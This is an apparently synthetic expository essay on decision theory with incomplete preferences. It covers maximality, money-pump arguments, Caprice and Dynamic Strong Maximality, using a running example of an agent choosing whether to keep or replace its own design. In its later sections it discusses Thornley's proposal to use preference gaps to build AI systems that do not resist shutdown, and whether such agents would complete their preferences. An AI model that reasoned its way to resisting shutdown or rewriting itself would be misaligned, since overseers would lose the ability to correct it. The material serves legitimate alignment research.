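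A completion is a ranking that may be impossible to express in numbers. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) show in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that if there are countably many options, Suzumura's condition guarantees a single utility function that respects every comparison. With uncountably many options, it does not. For example, if each option has two scores between 0 and 1, and options are ranked by the first score with the second only breaking ties, the ranking is complete and transitive but cannot be reproduced by assigning one number to each option.

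### A cycle and a gap from the same scores

Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified method for comparing options on three criteria. One option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three, unless it falls short by two or more points on some criterion, which acts as a veto. Three of their options show how much the veto matters:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
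|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Without the veto, A is better than B because it wins on criteria 1 and 3. B is better than C because it wins on criteria 1 and 2, and C is better than A because it wins on criteria 2 and 3. This is a strict cycle, so the comparisons have no completion. Each option is worse than one of the others, so maximality permits none of them.

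Restoring the veto turns all three preferences into gaps, because A is two points behind B on criterion 2, B is two points behind C on criterion 3, and C is two points behind A on criterion 1. Maximality now permits all three options, and the comparisons have thirteen completions, six of them without ties.

The agent would have to give up at least one strict preference to escape the cycle, whereas it could fill the three gaps without giving up anything. The cycle also exposes it to a *money pump*, a series of trades in which it pays a little at each step and ends up with the option it started with.

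If a finite menu contains no cycle of strict preferences, at least one option is undominated. A search that starts at any option and keeps moving to one the agent strictly prefers can never return to an earlier option, so it must stop at an undominated one. But comparisons can be inconsistent without a strict cycle. In an example from Gorno and Monteiro, an agent is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but strictly prefers c to a. Maximality permits b and c, although these preferences have no completion. A rule can therefore permit some options even when the comparisons behind it are inconsistent.

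### How a gap can look like a contradiction

The six-candidate agent denies that Keep is at least as good as Successor 3, and also denies that Successor 3 is at least as good as Keep. These denials are consistent if the agent's preferences are incomplete, because it has then left the two options unranked. A reader who assumes completeness will see a contradiction, because under that assumption the first denial implies a strict preference for Successor 3 and the second implies a strict preference for Keep.

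Treating the gaps as ties doesn't help, because it produces the same inconsistent pattern as in Gorno and Monteiro's example. Keep would tie with both Successor 3 and Successor 4, while Successor 3 remained strictly better than Successor 4. Bossert and Suzumura describe a well-known case from voting theory. The *Pareto rule* ranks one option at least as high as another only when everybody agrees, so it produces many gaps. The economist Amartya Sen studied a version that replaces every gap with a tie. His version ranks every pair, and its strict preferences are still transitive, but its weak preferences are not.

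An agent's choices can also mislead an observer. Suppose the agent chooses between two candidates on three separate occasions. It picks Successor 4 over Keep, Keep over Successor 3, and Successor 3 over Successor 4. Only the last choice reflects a preference, and in the other two cases the agent was free to pick either candidate. An observer who took all three choices as strict preferences would wrongly conclude that the agent has a strict cycle. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that when preferences are incomplete, choices can be intransitive in this way without being irrational.

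An observer who learned only which candidates are permissible could make the opposite mistake and infer a four-way tie. If we give 2 points to Successors 1, 2, 3 and Keep, 1 point to Successor 4 and none to Successor 5, the scores respect all the agent's strict preferences and give the top score to exactly the permissible candidates. Gorno and Monteiro prove that such a function exists for every menu, provided the preferences are transitive and some utility function respects them. An observer therefore can't distinguish gaps from ties using only the list of permissible options, but can do so by testing a small improvement to one of them.

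### When all functions approve and when some do

So far, one candidate has counted as at least as good as another only if every function in the set approves. We could instead require the approval of only one. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study both readings for agents with one utility function and several probability functions. Preferences that need unanimous approval are *Bewley preferences*, after Truman Bewley. Preferences that need the approval of at least one function are *justifiable preferences*, which Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper introduced in 2011. In symbols, x is at least as good as y if

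- **unanimous:** the smallest value of u(x) − u(y), over all u in the set, is at least 0
- **justifiable:** the largest value of u(x) − u(y), over all u in the set, is at least 0

The justifiable reading leaves no gaps, because any single function approves x over y or y over x. But transitivity fails for the six candidates:

1. Successor 4 is at least as good as Keep, because u1 gives them 6 and 4.
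2. Keep is at least as good as Successor 3, because u2 gives them 6 and 5.
3. Successor 4 is not at least as good as Successor 3, because every function gives Successor 3 a higher score.

Successor 3 is strictly better than Successor 4, so these comparisons form a cycle that contains a strict preference. The same two functions that allow 387 completions under unanimity therefore allow none when one function is enough to establish a preference.

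Uncertain probabilities cause an even odder result. The successor with the untested component has an expected score somewhere between 3 and 7. On the justifiable reading, a certain score of 4 is at least as good as this successor, because the successor's expected score might be only 3. The successor is also at least as good as a certain score of 6, because its expected score might be 7. Yet 6 is better than 4. Justifiable preferences can therefore violate even the weaker form of transitivity that Nakamura and Yanagita propose, which forbids this kind of reversal between certain results.

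The justifiable and unanimity readings both satisfy independence, and they give the same strict preferences unless some function scores two candidates equally. On the justifiable reading, x is strictly better than y when no function scores y at least as high as x, which means that every function scores x higher. Maximality therefore permits the same four candidates on either reading.

The justifiable reading makes more sense as an account of permission than of what is at least as good as what. On a menu of two, a candidate passes maximality or E-admissibility if just one function ranks it at least as high as the alternative. So the agent may choose Successor 4 over Keep, and Keep over Successor 3, but may not choose Successor 4 over Successor 3. These verdicts would be inconsistent as statements about goodness, but they are compatible as permissions, because permissions need not be transitive.

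### What the agent's preferences settle

An agent with gaps in its preferences still settles every comparison on which all its utility functions agree, and gaps elsewhere do not weaken those comparisons. If the only choice is between Keep and Successor 5, the agent must keep its present design. If Successors 3, 4 and 5 are the only candidates, it must install Successor 3. If all the options are available, it must not install Successor 4 or 5, however it might later fill its gaps.

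The utility functions can also agree about a whole menu without agreeing about any pair of candidates on it. For example, at every weight some other candidate beats Keep, but no single candidate beats it at every weight. What the agent should conclude depends on what a gap in its preferences is.

### Three readings of a gap

**The agent has no preference.** On this reading, the agent's preferences consist only of the comparisons it makes. It may become Successor 1, because it prefers nothing on the menu to Successor 1. It may also keep its present design, for the same reason. No weight is the correct one, so it does not count against Keep that at each weight some rival beats it. Cailloux and Destercke regard the gaps produced by vetoes as this kind, because those gaps remain even when the method is fully specified.

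If it is indeterminate which preference the agent has, each completion is an acceptable way of making its preferences precise, much as there are many acceptable places to draw the line between short and tall people. It is then neither definitely true nor definitely false that the agent prefers Successor 3 to Keep. But if the acceptable completions are the weighted sums, it is definitely true that the agent prefers something to Keep, since at every weight some option is preferred to Keep.

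It is harder to say whether the agent may become Successor 1, because it is indeterminate whether Successor 1 is best. A principle that permitted only what is definitely best would permit nothing on this menu. *Prospectism*, which Caspar Hare leans towards, applies the same test as E-admissibility, so it permits Successor 1 and forbids Keep.

**The agent does not know its preference.** Suppose there is a correct weight, but the agent doesn't know what it is. Successor 1 is then the best choice if the weight is at least 4/7 and a mistake otherwise. The agent cannot tell whether Successor 1 is best, but it can still ask whether choosing it is reasonable given what it knows. If it considers all weights equally likely, and u1 and u2 share a common scale, it should install Successor 3, which has the highest average score, 6.

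It would do better still to find out the correct weight before changing itself. If it could then install whichever candidate was best, its expected score would be about 7.8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.8 points to find out. An agent that has no preference would have nothing to find out, which suggests a test for telling the two cases apart. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone the choice. Paying to postpone makes sense for someone who expects to learn their preference, but it is less clear why anyone would pay if there were nothing to learn.

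Sometimes it is an observer who lacks information instead. In another of Cailloux and Destercke's examples, all we know about a person is that they prefer an option with scores (0, 0, 2) to one with scores (0, 4, 0), and that a criterion on which two options score equally has no effect on their preference. We can infer that they prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but we cannot tell how they would rank (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2), even though their preferences may be complete. Designers who infer a program's preferences from a limited set of tests are in the same position. If they report that a successor is permissible, they may mean only that they have found nothing against it.

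The first reading seems the most natural for a program whose code consists of two utility functions and a test for unanimity, because the code contains no further fact to be discovered. All three readings are plausible for people, and one person may have gaps of more than one kind.

### Whether permission guides action

A rule that permits almost every action seems to give an agent little help in choosing. Bales and colleagues make this complaint about maximin and maximax. The worst outcome someone can imagine might follow from any action they take, in which case maximin permits every action. The same complaint applies to maximality when an agent has many utility functions. With 30 independent functions, maximality would rarely exclude even one of 1,000 successors.

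The usual reply is that permission is itself a verdict. Bales and colleagues observe that standard expected utility theory offers no advice to an agent with gaps in its preferences, because the theory needs a utility function that cannot be constructed for such an agent. Maximality does give the agent an answer, and that answer could be wrong. Someone who believes that an agent should keep its present design whenever it is in doubt would reject maximality's permission to change it, but standard expected utility theory gives no advice here for them to reject. Competitiveness, the principle Bales and colleagues propose, also only ever gives permissions, yet it conflicts with prospectism in Hare's case of the two opaque boxes.

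Permission also has a practical use. An agent that knows the remaining candidates are all permissible can stop deliberating and pick one, because comparing them again by its present preferences will not reveal a mistake. There may be better and worse ways to pick. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, offers a rational analysis of decisions with incomplete preferences and uses it to explain several supposed anomalies in human behaviour, including the tendency to stay with the status quo. An agent with that tendency would keep its present design whenever that was permissible.

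This reply answers the objection that the rule gives no verdict, but the rule may still be of little use for predicting what the agent will become. A designer who learns that 900 of 1,000 successors are permissible can rule out only 100. However, a rule that always selected a single successor would have to rely on something other than the agent's preferences, as maximin does when its answer depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function. If the preferences contain too little information to settle the choice, the remedy is to add more, because a stricter rule would only hide the gap.

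### Agents with both gaps and cycles

Some agents have gaps and cycles at once. Suppose an agent has four utility functions that rank four candidates as follows:

| Function | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |

The agent considers one candidate at least as good as another when at least three of the four functions rank it at least as high. By three functions to one, it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The functions split evenly over A and C, and over B and D, so the agent's preferences have gaps there. Its comparisons are also inconsistent, and maximality permits none of the four candidates.

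A single set of utility functions cannot represent this agent under unanimity, because unanimity is always transitive. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, show that a set of *sets* of functions can represent a very wide class of preferences, including those that are neither complete nor transitive. For this agent, the sets are the four groups of three functions. One candidate is at least as good as another when every function in at least one group ranks it at least as high. Equivalently, at least one function in each of the six pairs must rank it at least as high.

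*Coalitional expected multi utility theory* (2019) describes such representations as especially suitable for a decision maker that consists of several individuals, where violations of transitivity are routine. A program whose components vote on changes to its own code might be in this position.

Filling the gaps in this agent's preferences would not remove its cycle. If we lower the threshold to two approvals out of four, A ties with C and B ties with D, so every pair is ranked. But the agent still prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

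Experiments may show gaps and cycles together in people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses 50 investment decisions by each of 154 people. In each round, the subject divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different one of three possible states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Asset prices changed from round to round.

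The researchers looked for two patterns. The first is a *pairwise reversal*, in which someone chooses portfolio x when they could have afforded y, and on another occasion chooses y when they could have afforded x, with money to spare in at least one case. The researchers interpret this as a failure of completeness, because someone maximising a complete preference would not do it. The second is a longer cycle that contains no pairwise reversal, which they interpret as a failure of transitivity. The experiment needed three assets because with only two, any set of choices that contains a cycle also contains a pairwise reversal.

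Only 20 of the 154 subjects (13%) showed no violations. The other 134 all made at least one pairwise reversal, and 25 (16%) also had longer cycles that contained no reversal. The median subject had four pairwise reversals and ten cycles of all kinds. The violations were mostly small. For the median subject, shrinking every budget by 3.6% would have removed them all.

Uncertainty about the probabilities does not seem to cause the reversals and cycles, and this fits Nielsen and Rigotti's results. In a matching experiment, 168 people knew that each state had a probability of one third, and their median counts were four reversals and seven cycles.

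Dembo and colleagues conclude that the violations come from both incompleteness and intransitivity, but their data do not establish either cause. Gaps in preferences would lead to pairwise reversals, but so would careless mistakes or tastes that change during the session, and the small size of the violations fits all three explanations. The six-candidate agent's choices can form a cycle even though its preferences are transitive, so the 25 subjects with longer cycles might also have had gaps but no cycles in their preferences.

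## Whether an agent with gaps has reason to complete its preferences

Consistent preferences can still lead an agent to bad results. If an agent with gaps in its preferences keeps missing results that it prefers to the ones it gets, it has a reason to change itself, and it could do so by filling the gaps. The main dispute about whether gaps cause such losses began between two AI researchers, John Wentworth and Nate Soares.

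### From a committee to a contract

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that gaps in its preferences do an agent no harm. He imagined a two-member committee ordering a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes its order only when both agree, so it keeps whichever topping it already has. No series of trades can bring the committee back to where it started but with a loss, because it never accepts a trade that lowers either member's score. Yet no single utility function describes its choices. Wentworth treated the gap between the two toppings as a real preference for keeping the current one, and he suggested that markets and human minds work in a similar way.

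Soares objected, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), that a competent agent also takes sure gains. Suppose a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both and Alice then handed Bob a pepper, each would gain one pepper. Soares thinks clever traders would find a way to do this. They would still need a shared idea of a fair split, because the scales of their utility functions are arbitrary and cannot determine how to divide the gains.

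Wentworth came to agree. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell in 2023, concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They were partly motivated by the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps in designing AI systems that do not resist shutdown. That proposal would probably fail if such systems tended to complete their own preferences.

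### The argument for completing

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a pair of friends, David and John, who share a pizza and score the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above both toppings and John ranks it below them. As a pair, they therefore have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

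The argument has five steps:

1. **The veto rule.** The agent holds one option at a time and receives offers to swap it for another. It accepts only if every utility function approves.
2. **Strong incompleteness.** There are three options such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.
3. **The contract.** Before any offers arrive, the agent can commit itself to accepting some swaps from A to C and some from C to B. If it balances the two, its chance of ending up with C stays the same, and some of its chance of A becomes a chance of B.
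4. **The alternative.** An agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already behaves like a utility maximiser.
5. **Stability.** Strongly incomplete preferences therefore always leave something to gain from a contract that adds preferences, and only a utility maximiser has no such reason to change.

Step 4 is the easiest to prove. Suppose an agent has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z. If it preferred x to z, then x, z and y would form the pattern in step 2. Without strong incompleteness, it must therefore have no preference between x and z either. We can then sort all the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a strict ranking between groups, and give each group a number. The result is a utility function. (It treats any remaining gaps as ties, which makes no difference to which option the agent prefers.)

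Strong incompleteness is common, because an agent has it whenever a gap in its preferences remains after one of the options is slightly improved. The agent with six candidate successors has it, with Successor 4 as A, Successor 3 as B and Keep as C.

### What the veto rule costs

A small case shows where the gain in step 3 comes from. Suppose David and John start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2, and receive one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy. If they have anchovy, the offer is pepperoni. They have four possible policies:

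| Policy | Final pizza, with equal chances | David | John | Completion that it matches, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| Accept both | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Accept only the first | Anchovy for certain | 3 | 1 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only the second | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

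Under the veto rule, neither trade happens, because John blocks the first and David blocks the second. Refusing both is the only dominated policy of the four, since accepting both is better for David and for John.

It is also the only policy that is not optimal under any completion. An agent with complete preferences would refuse anchovy only if it considered mushroom at least as good, and would refuse pepperoni only if it considered anchovy at least as good. By transitivity, it would then consider mushroom at least as good as pepperoni, which contradicts David and John's shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

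The other three policies each match a different completion. Accepting only the first trade follows David's ranking, and accepting only the second follows John's. The case therefore gives the pair a reason to stop refusing both trades, but not to adopt any particular completion. If we compare the policies by weighted sums of the two scores, accepting both trades ranks first when David's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. The pair would need an exchange rate, or some standard of fairness, to know whether David's weight lies in that range.

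### Why the contract needs a random draw

Accepting both trades works less well when one offer is more common than the other. Suppose the pair start with mushroom with probability 1/3 and anchovy with probability 2/3. If they accept both trades, they finish with anchovy a third of the time and pepperoni two thirds of the time. John's expected score rises from 4/3 to 7/3, but David's stays at 7/3, because he loses one point when they start with anchovy and gains two when they start with mushroom, which happens half as often.

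They can share the gain by accepting the first trade always and the second half the time:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 7/3 | 4/3 |
| Accept the first, and the second half the time | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 8/3 | 5/3 |

The first trade turns the 1/3 chance of mushroom into anchovy. Half of the original 2/3 chance of anchovy, which is also 1/3, turns into pepperoni. The chance of anchovy is therefore still 2/3, and the only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni. David and John each gain 1/3 of a point. They would gain whatever value they gave anchovy, because its probability does not change.

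In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David make the random draw once, when they sign the contract. With probability 1/2 they adopt the completion under which they accept both trades. Otherwise they adopt David's ranking, under which they accept only the first. John must agree before the draw. If the draw selects David's ranking, John's expected score is 1, which is less than the 4/3 he would have had without a contract.

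The draw matters even more at starting chances of 1/4 and 3/4. Refusing both trades then gives David a score of 2.5 and John 1.25, and none of the other three fixed policies is better for both. Accepting both trades would lower David's score by a quarter of a point. But if they always accept the first trade and accept the second a third of the time, their expected scores rise to 2.75 and 1.5. The pair therefore prefer a lottery over completions to their present preferences, although they would not prefer either completion on its own.

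For other starting chances, the argument uses continuity. The chance of ending up with C rises smoothly with the probability of accepting the first trade and falls smoothly with the probability of accepting the second, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged. This requires both trades to have some chance of being offered. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return, and the contract brings no gain.

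Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and leave several details open. When preferences have many gaps, the parties must bargain over which completions to draw from, and bargaining can break down. If David and John expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they might use bets or insurance instead. If someone often offers sausage in exchange for mushroom, mushroom has resale value, which falls as trading time runs out. The contract would then have to specify a policy for responding to events instead of a fixed ranking of toppings.

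### A gain with no winning case

The improvement is less straightforward than it looks from the expected scores. In the half-and-half case, the contract gives the pair anchovy where they would have kept mushroom, and pepperoni where they would have kept anchovy. In each swap, their preferences have a gap between the two pizzas, so whichever pizza they start with, they do not prefer the result of the contract to the result of refusing.

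This case has the same structure as Hare's puzzle of the two opaque boxes, so the same dispute applies. Competitiveness permits the pair to refuse both trades, because refusing never gives them a result they disprefer. Francis and Gustafsson argue against a close relative of this principle, which they call *Statewise Maximality*, and for stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, the pair must prefer the contract, since it gives them the same chance of anchovy and replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni.

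So the third step of the argument depends on stochastic dominance or on comparing expected scores. Assuming one of these seems reasonable, given how much a defender of Competitiveness has to give up. Accepting the contract would not even violate negative dominance, since the pair prefer pepperoni, one of its possible results, to mushroom, one of the possible results of refusing.

The loss is harder to deny when the offers come one after the other. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. Decision theorists call this a *single-sweetening money pump*, because the last option is a sweetened version of the first. Under the veto rule, the pair refuse the first swap and keep mushroom, even though they could certainly have had pepperoni by making both swaps.

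### Thornley's reply

Thornley accepts that the veto rule leads to this loss, but he blames the rule, not the gaps. A gap between mushroom and anchovy leaves the agent free to swap or refuse, and the veto rule adds the requirement that it keep what it has.

He proposes another rule, which he calls *Caprice* after a similar rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, rejects any whose result is dominated by that of another available sequence, and picks arbitrarily among the rest.

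We can test the rules on the sweetening pump and its mirror image, the *single-souring money pump*, in which the pair start with pepperoni, can swap it for anchovy, and can then swap the anchovy for mushroom.

| Rule | Possible results of the sweetening pump | Possible results of the souring pump |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Pick freely at every gap | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom |
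| Caprice | Anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni or anchovy |

Mushroom is the dominated result in both pumps. The veto rule guarantees it in the first pump but avoids it in the second. Picking freely risks it in both, and only Caprice always avoids it.

In the souring pump, Caprice requires the agent to remember what it gave up. After the pair swap pepperoni for anchovy, Caprice forbids them from swapping anchovy for mushroom, because they could have kept pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom. Some philosophers object that a rational agent should consider only the options it still has. On this view, the pair may take mushroom, because pepperoni is gone and they have a gap between anchovy and mushroom.

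The objection has some force as a claim about rationality, but it does not show that an agent must suffer the loss. Following Caprice never requires the agent to choose against a preference. To see why, suppose the agent has reached a second choice because one option there, x, is not worse than anything it gave up. Suppose also that it prefers another option there, y, to x, but Caprice forbids y because the agent gave up something better, z. Then z is better than y and y is better than x, so z is better than x, which contradicts the first assumption. Agents with cyclic preferences are worse off, because sticking to a plan lets them escape a money pump only if they are willing to choose against a preference at some point.

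### Traders who do not look ahead

Caprice requires foresight, because an agent that doesn't know that anchovy leads to pepperoni has no reason to give up its mushroom. Thornley thinks this creates a dilemma for the argument. If the agent foresees the later offer, it can follow Caprice and lose nothing. If it doesn't, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no motive to change its preferences.

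*Why Not Subagents?* already discusses part of this problem. Its traders ignore the future when they accept or refuse a swap, but consider it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell call this *inconsistent myopia*. They reply that the foresight could come from somewhere else, such as a designer, natural selection or an AI system's training, which would shape a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

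This reply supports only a narrower version of the argument, in which a far-sighted designer has a reason to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. It doesn't give the agent itself a reason to do so, and a designer may have other goals that favour leaving the gaps in place, as in Thornley's proposal for shutdown.

Thornley adds that even the designer's gain depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between A and B and must pick one. Half the time, picking B would lead to an offer of A+, an improved version of A. The other half of the time, picking A would lead to an offer of B+, an improved version of B. Whatever the agent's probability of picking A, it has a 50% chance of missing the improved offer. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, always picking B lowers the chance of missing out to 40%, but only an agent that can tell the two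 situations apart can lower it to zero.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the designer can also influence the second choice. Under the veto rule, an agent that holds B will refuse A+, and an agent that holds A will refuse B+. If the designer turns the gap between A and B into a tie, the agent will accept either improvement whenever it is offered. So completion can help an agent with no foresight even when neither money pump is more likely than the other.

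Wentworth also thinks that foresight is the wrong thing to focus on, because real agents look ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Caprice can handle this if the agent treats each choice as a lottery. Suppose the pair have mushroom, and that swapping it for anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni with probability q. If they plan to accept that offer, the swap has an expected score of 3 − q for David and 1 + 2q for John. Mushroom scores 1 for David and 2 for John. When q is at least 1/2, the pair must make the swap, because it scores at least as well as mushroom for John and better for David. When q is lower, mushroom still scores higher for John, and they may keep it. They might regret this if pepperoni would have been on offer, but it was not a bad plan given what they knew.

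### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a similar rule and proves theorems about it. It starts from *strong maximality*, which Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) for agents whose preferences need not be transitive. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until it can eliminate no more.

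Suppose an agent prefers a to b, is indifferent between b and c, and has no view on how a compares with c. Maximality permits both a and c, but strong maximality permits only a, because the agent considers c exactly as good as b and prefers a to b. Bradley proves that strong maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the agent's comparisons meet Suzumura's condition, which forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. When a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, strong maximality permits the same options as maximality.

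*Dynamic Strong Maximality* extends the rule to sequences of choices. A plan is permissible at a given point if it passes two tests:

1. It is strongly maximal among the plans that are still available.
2. No other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

The second test works like a partial tie-breaker. In the souring pump, anchovy and mushroom both pass the first test once pepperoni is gone. But at the start, when pepperoni was available, anchovy was permissible and mushroom was not, so the agent keeps the anchovy.

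Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would allow it to. When the agent knows what each choice leads to, Suzumura's condition alone makes it unexploitable, even if it cannot look ahead. Being opportunistic takes more, and the theorems cover several ways of planning:

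- If the agent knows the outcome of every choice and replans at each step, it can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others.
- If some events are uncertain, an acceptable plan remains acceptable as events unfold, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- If the agent plans by working backwards from the final choices, the same result holds without that proviso. Plain strong maximality is not enough here, because working backwards compares options only locally and can still end in a dominated result.

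The results hold for decision problems of any finite size. They assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, that it has precise probabilities, and that it values an uncertain plan by its expected score on each function. They also assume that the agent knows the structure of its decision problem. If it has never considered that anchovy might lead to pepperoni, it may keep its mushroom and regret it. As Petersen points out, complete preferences do not prevent this, since an agent that considered mushroom and anchovy exactly equal could make the same mistake.

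These theorems undercut the claim that only complete preferences are stable. Signing a contract commits an agent to a plan, and an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality is never on a plan that another available plan dominates. In the half-and-half pizza case, before the agent learned which pizza it had, it would rule out the plan of refusing both trades. It could then follow any of the other three plans without changing its preferences. If it started planning only after it saw the pizza, it could refuse the one offer it received, but by then no available plan would be better.

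An agent with gaps still has one reason to commit in advance, because a random choice between two permissible plans can be worse than a third plan on every function. Both Caprice and Dynamic Strong Maximality let the agent pick arbitrarily among undominated plans. Suppose it expects to toss a coin between accepting only the first trade and accepting only the second. Its expected scores on the two functions are then 2.25 and 1.75, whereas accepting both trades gives 2.5 and 2. An agent that foresees this should decide on a plan now, but it can leave its other gaps open.

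### Whether planning amounts to completing

Wentworth replies to Petersen that the rule merely moves the completion to the start, since the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Other critics make the point in terms of subagents, arguing that such an agent cannot gain from a contract because it already makes the trades that bargaining subagents would agree to.

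This is partly true. If the agent can randomise, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of its utility functions, and so does the result of any efficient bargain. The resemblance also grows as the plan covers more of the future. Suppose the pair face the half-and-half case twice and add up their scores. If they follow David's ranking the first time and John's the second, they expect totals of 4.5 and 3.5. Accepting both trades both times gives 5 and 4. Each policy was permissible when the pair faced the case once, but the combination is dominated. An agent that plans for both occasions must therefore avoid trading off its utility functions at very different rates from one occasion to the next.

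Several plans remain permissible. The pair could follow David's ranking twice for totals of 6 and 2, follow John's twice for 3 and 5, or accept both trades on one occasion and follow either ranking on the other. As with Petersen's mule, the plan the agent happens to pick does not reveal complete preferences.

An agent with a gap can also refuse to pay anything to move from A to B, from B to A, or from A to B+. No agent with complete preferences would refuse all three. If it refused the first two payments, however small, it would have to consider A and B equal, and would then pay a little for B+. Thornley's proposal relies on this difference, since he wants a system that will not spend resources to hasten or prevent its own shutdown. The question of trammelling is whether the difference lasts through a long series of choices.

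How much the dispute matters depends on what we want to know. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) distinguishes whether an advanced AI system will actually decide by maximising expected utility from whether we can usefully model it as if it did. He takes Thornley to be concerned with the first question. On the second, he suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds, though he does not defend this in detail. The pizza case gives some support to this suspicion when an agent plans far ahead, because a single exchange rate may then predict much of what it does. However, an observer would have to see some of the agent's choices before learning what that rate was.

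Another objection to keeping gaps is that any capable agent with incomplete preferences could be given complete ones, without losing capability, by adding a rule for settling the gaps. The resulting agent would often be simpler, because it would not need to remember the options it had turned down. This seems right as a point about engineering. A weighted sum takes one line of code, and a designer or training process that favours simple designs might well end up with one.

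But simplicity is a reason for the agent to change only if its utility functions reward it, for example because a simpler design saves computing time. The choice of rule also matters more than the objection implies, because settling the gaps in favour of u1 leads to Successor 1, while settling them in favour of u2 leads to the very different Successor 2.

### Three cases for keeping the present design

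The agent with six candidates can treat these arguments as evidence about the score of one candidate, Keep. Suppose Successors 1, 2 and 3 have complete preferences, while Keep and Successors 4 and 5 have gaps. Keep's score depends on how well the present design will perform according to the agent's own utility functions, and therefore on the rule the design uses to handle its gaps. The scores of the other five candidates stay the same.

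| Keep's scores on u1 and u2 | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4 and 6 | Permissible | Forbidden |
| 6 and 6 | Permissible | Permissible |

Keeping the present design might score only 3 and 4 on the two utility functions, for example if that design follows the veto rule in a world full of sweetening pumps. Successor 3 would then score higher on both functions, so both rules would require the agent to change. Only Successors 1, 2 and 3 would be permissible, and all three have complete preferences, so the agent would have to complete its own.

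That last step depends on which candidates are available. Suppose we add a seventh candidate that has the same gaps as the present design, follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, and scores 6 and 6. The agent must still give up its present design, but it may now choose a successor with gaps. If it can change its decision rule separately from its preferences, the disadvantages of the veto rule give it a reason to replace that rule, but not to complete its preferences.

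**Keep scores 4 and 6.** This is the original example, in which only a lottery beats Keep. The pizza case with starting chances of 1/4 and 3/4 has the same form, since the pair preferred a random draw between two completions to their present preferences but did not prefer either completion on its own. E-admissibility requires the agent to complete its preferences. Maximality also requires this if the agent can randomise and commit to the result, but otherwise allows the agent to keep its present preferences.

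**If Keep scores 6 on both functions**, the present design handles its gaps well. When the weight on u1 is between 4/9 and 1/2, it scores at least as high as every other candidate, so both rules permit it, and no lottery over the others is better on both functions. Successors 1, 2 and 3 also remain permissible, so the agent may complete its preferences but does not have to.

In the third case, the agent has no special reason to keep its gaps. An agent usually has a reason to preserve a strict preference, because a successor without it might choose something that the agent now considers worse. Thornley concedes that this reasoning does not extend to gaps. If the agent has a gap between x and y, a successor that always chooses x over y does nothing that the agent disprefers. When a menu includes a perfect maximiser for each completion, all of them are permissible too.

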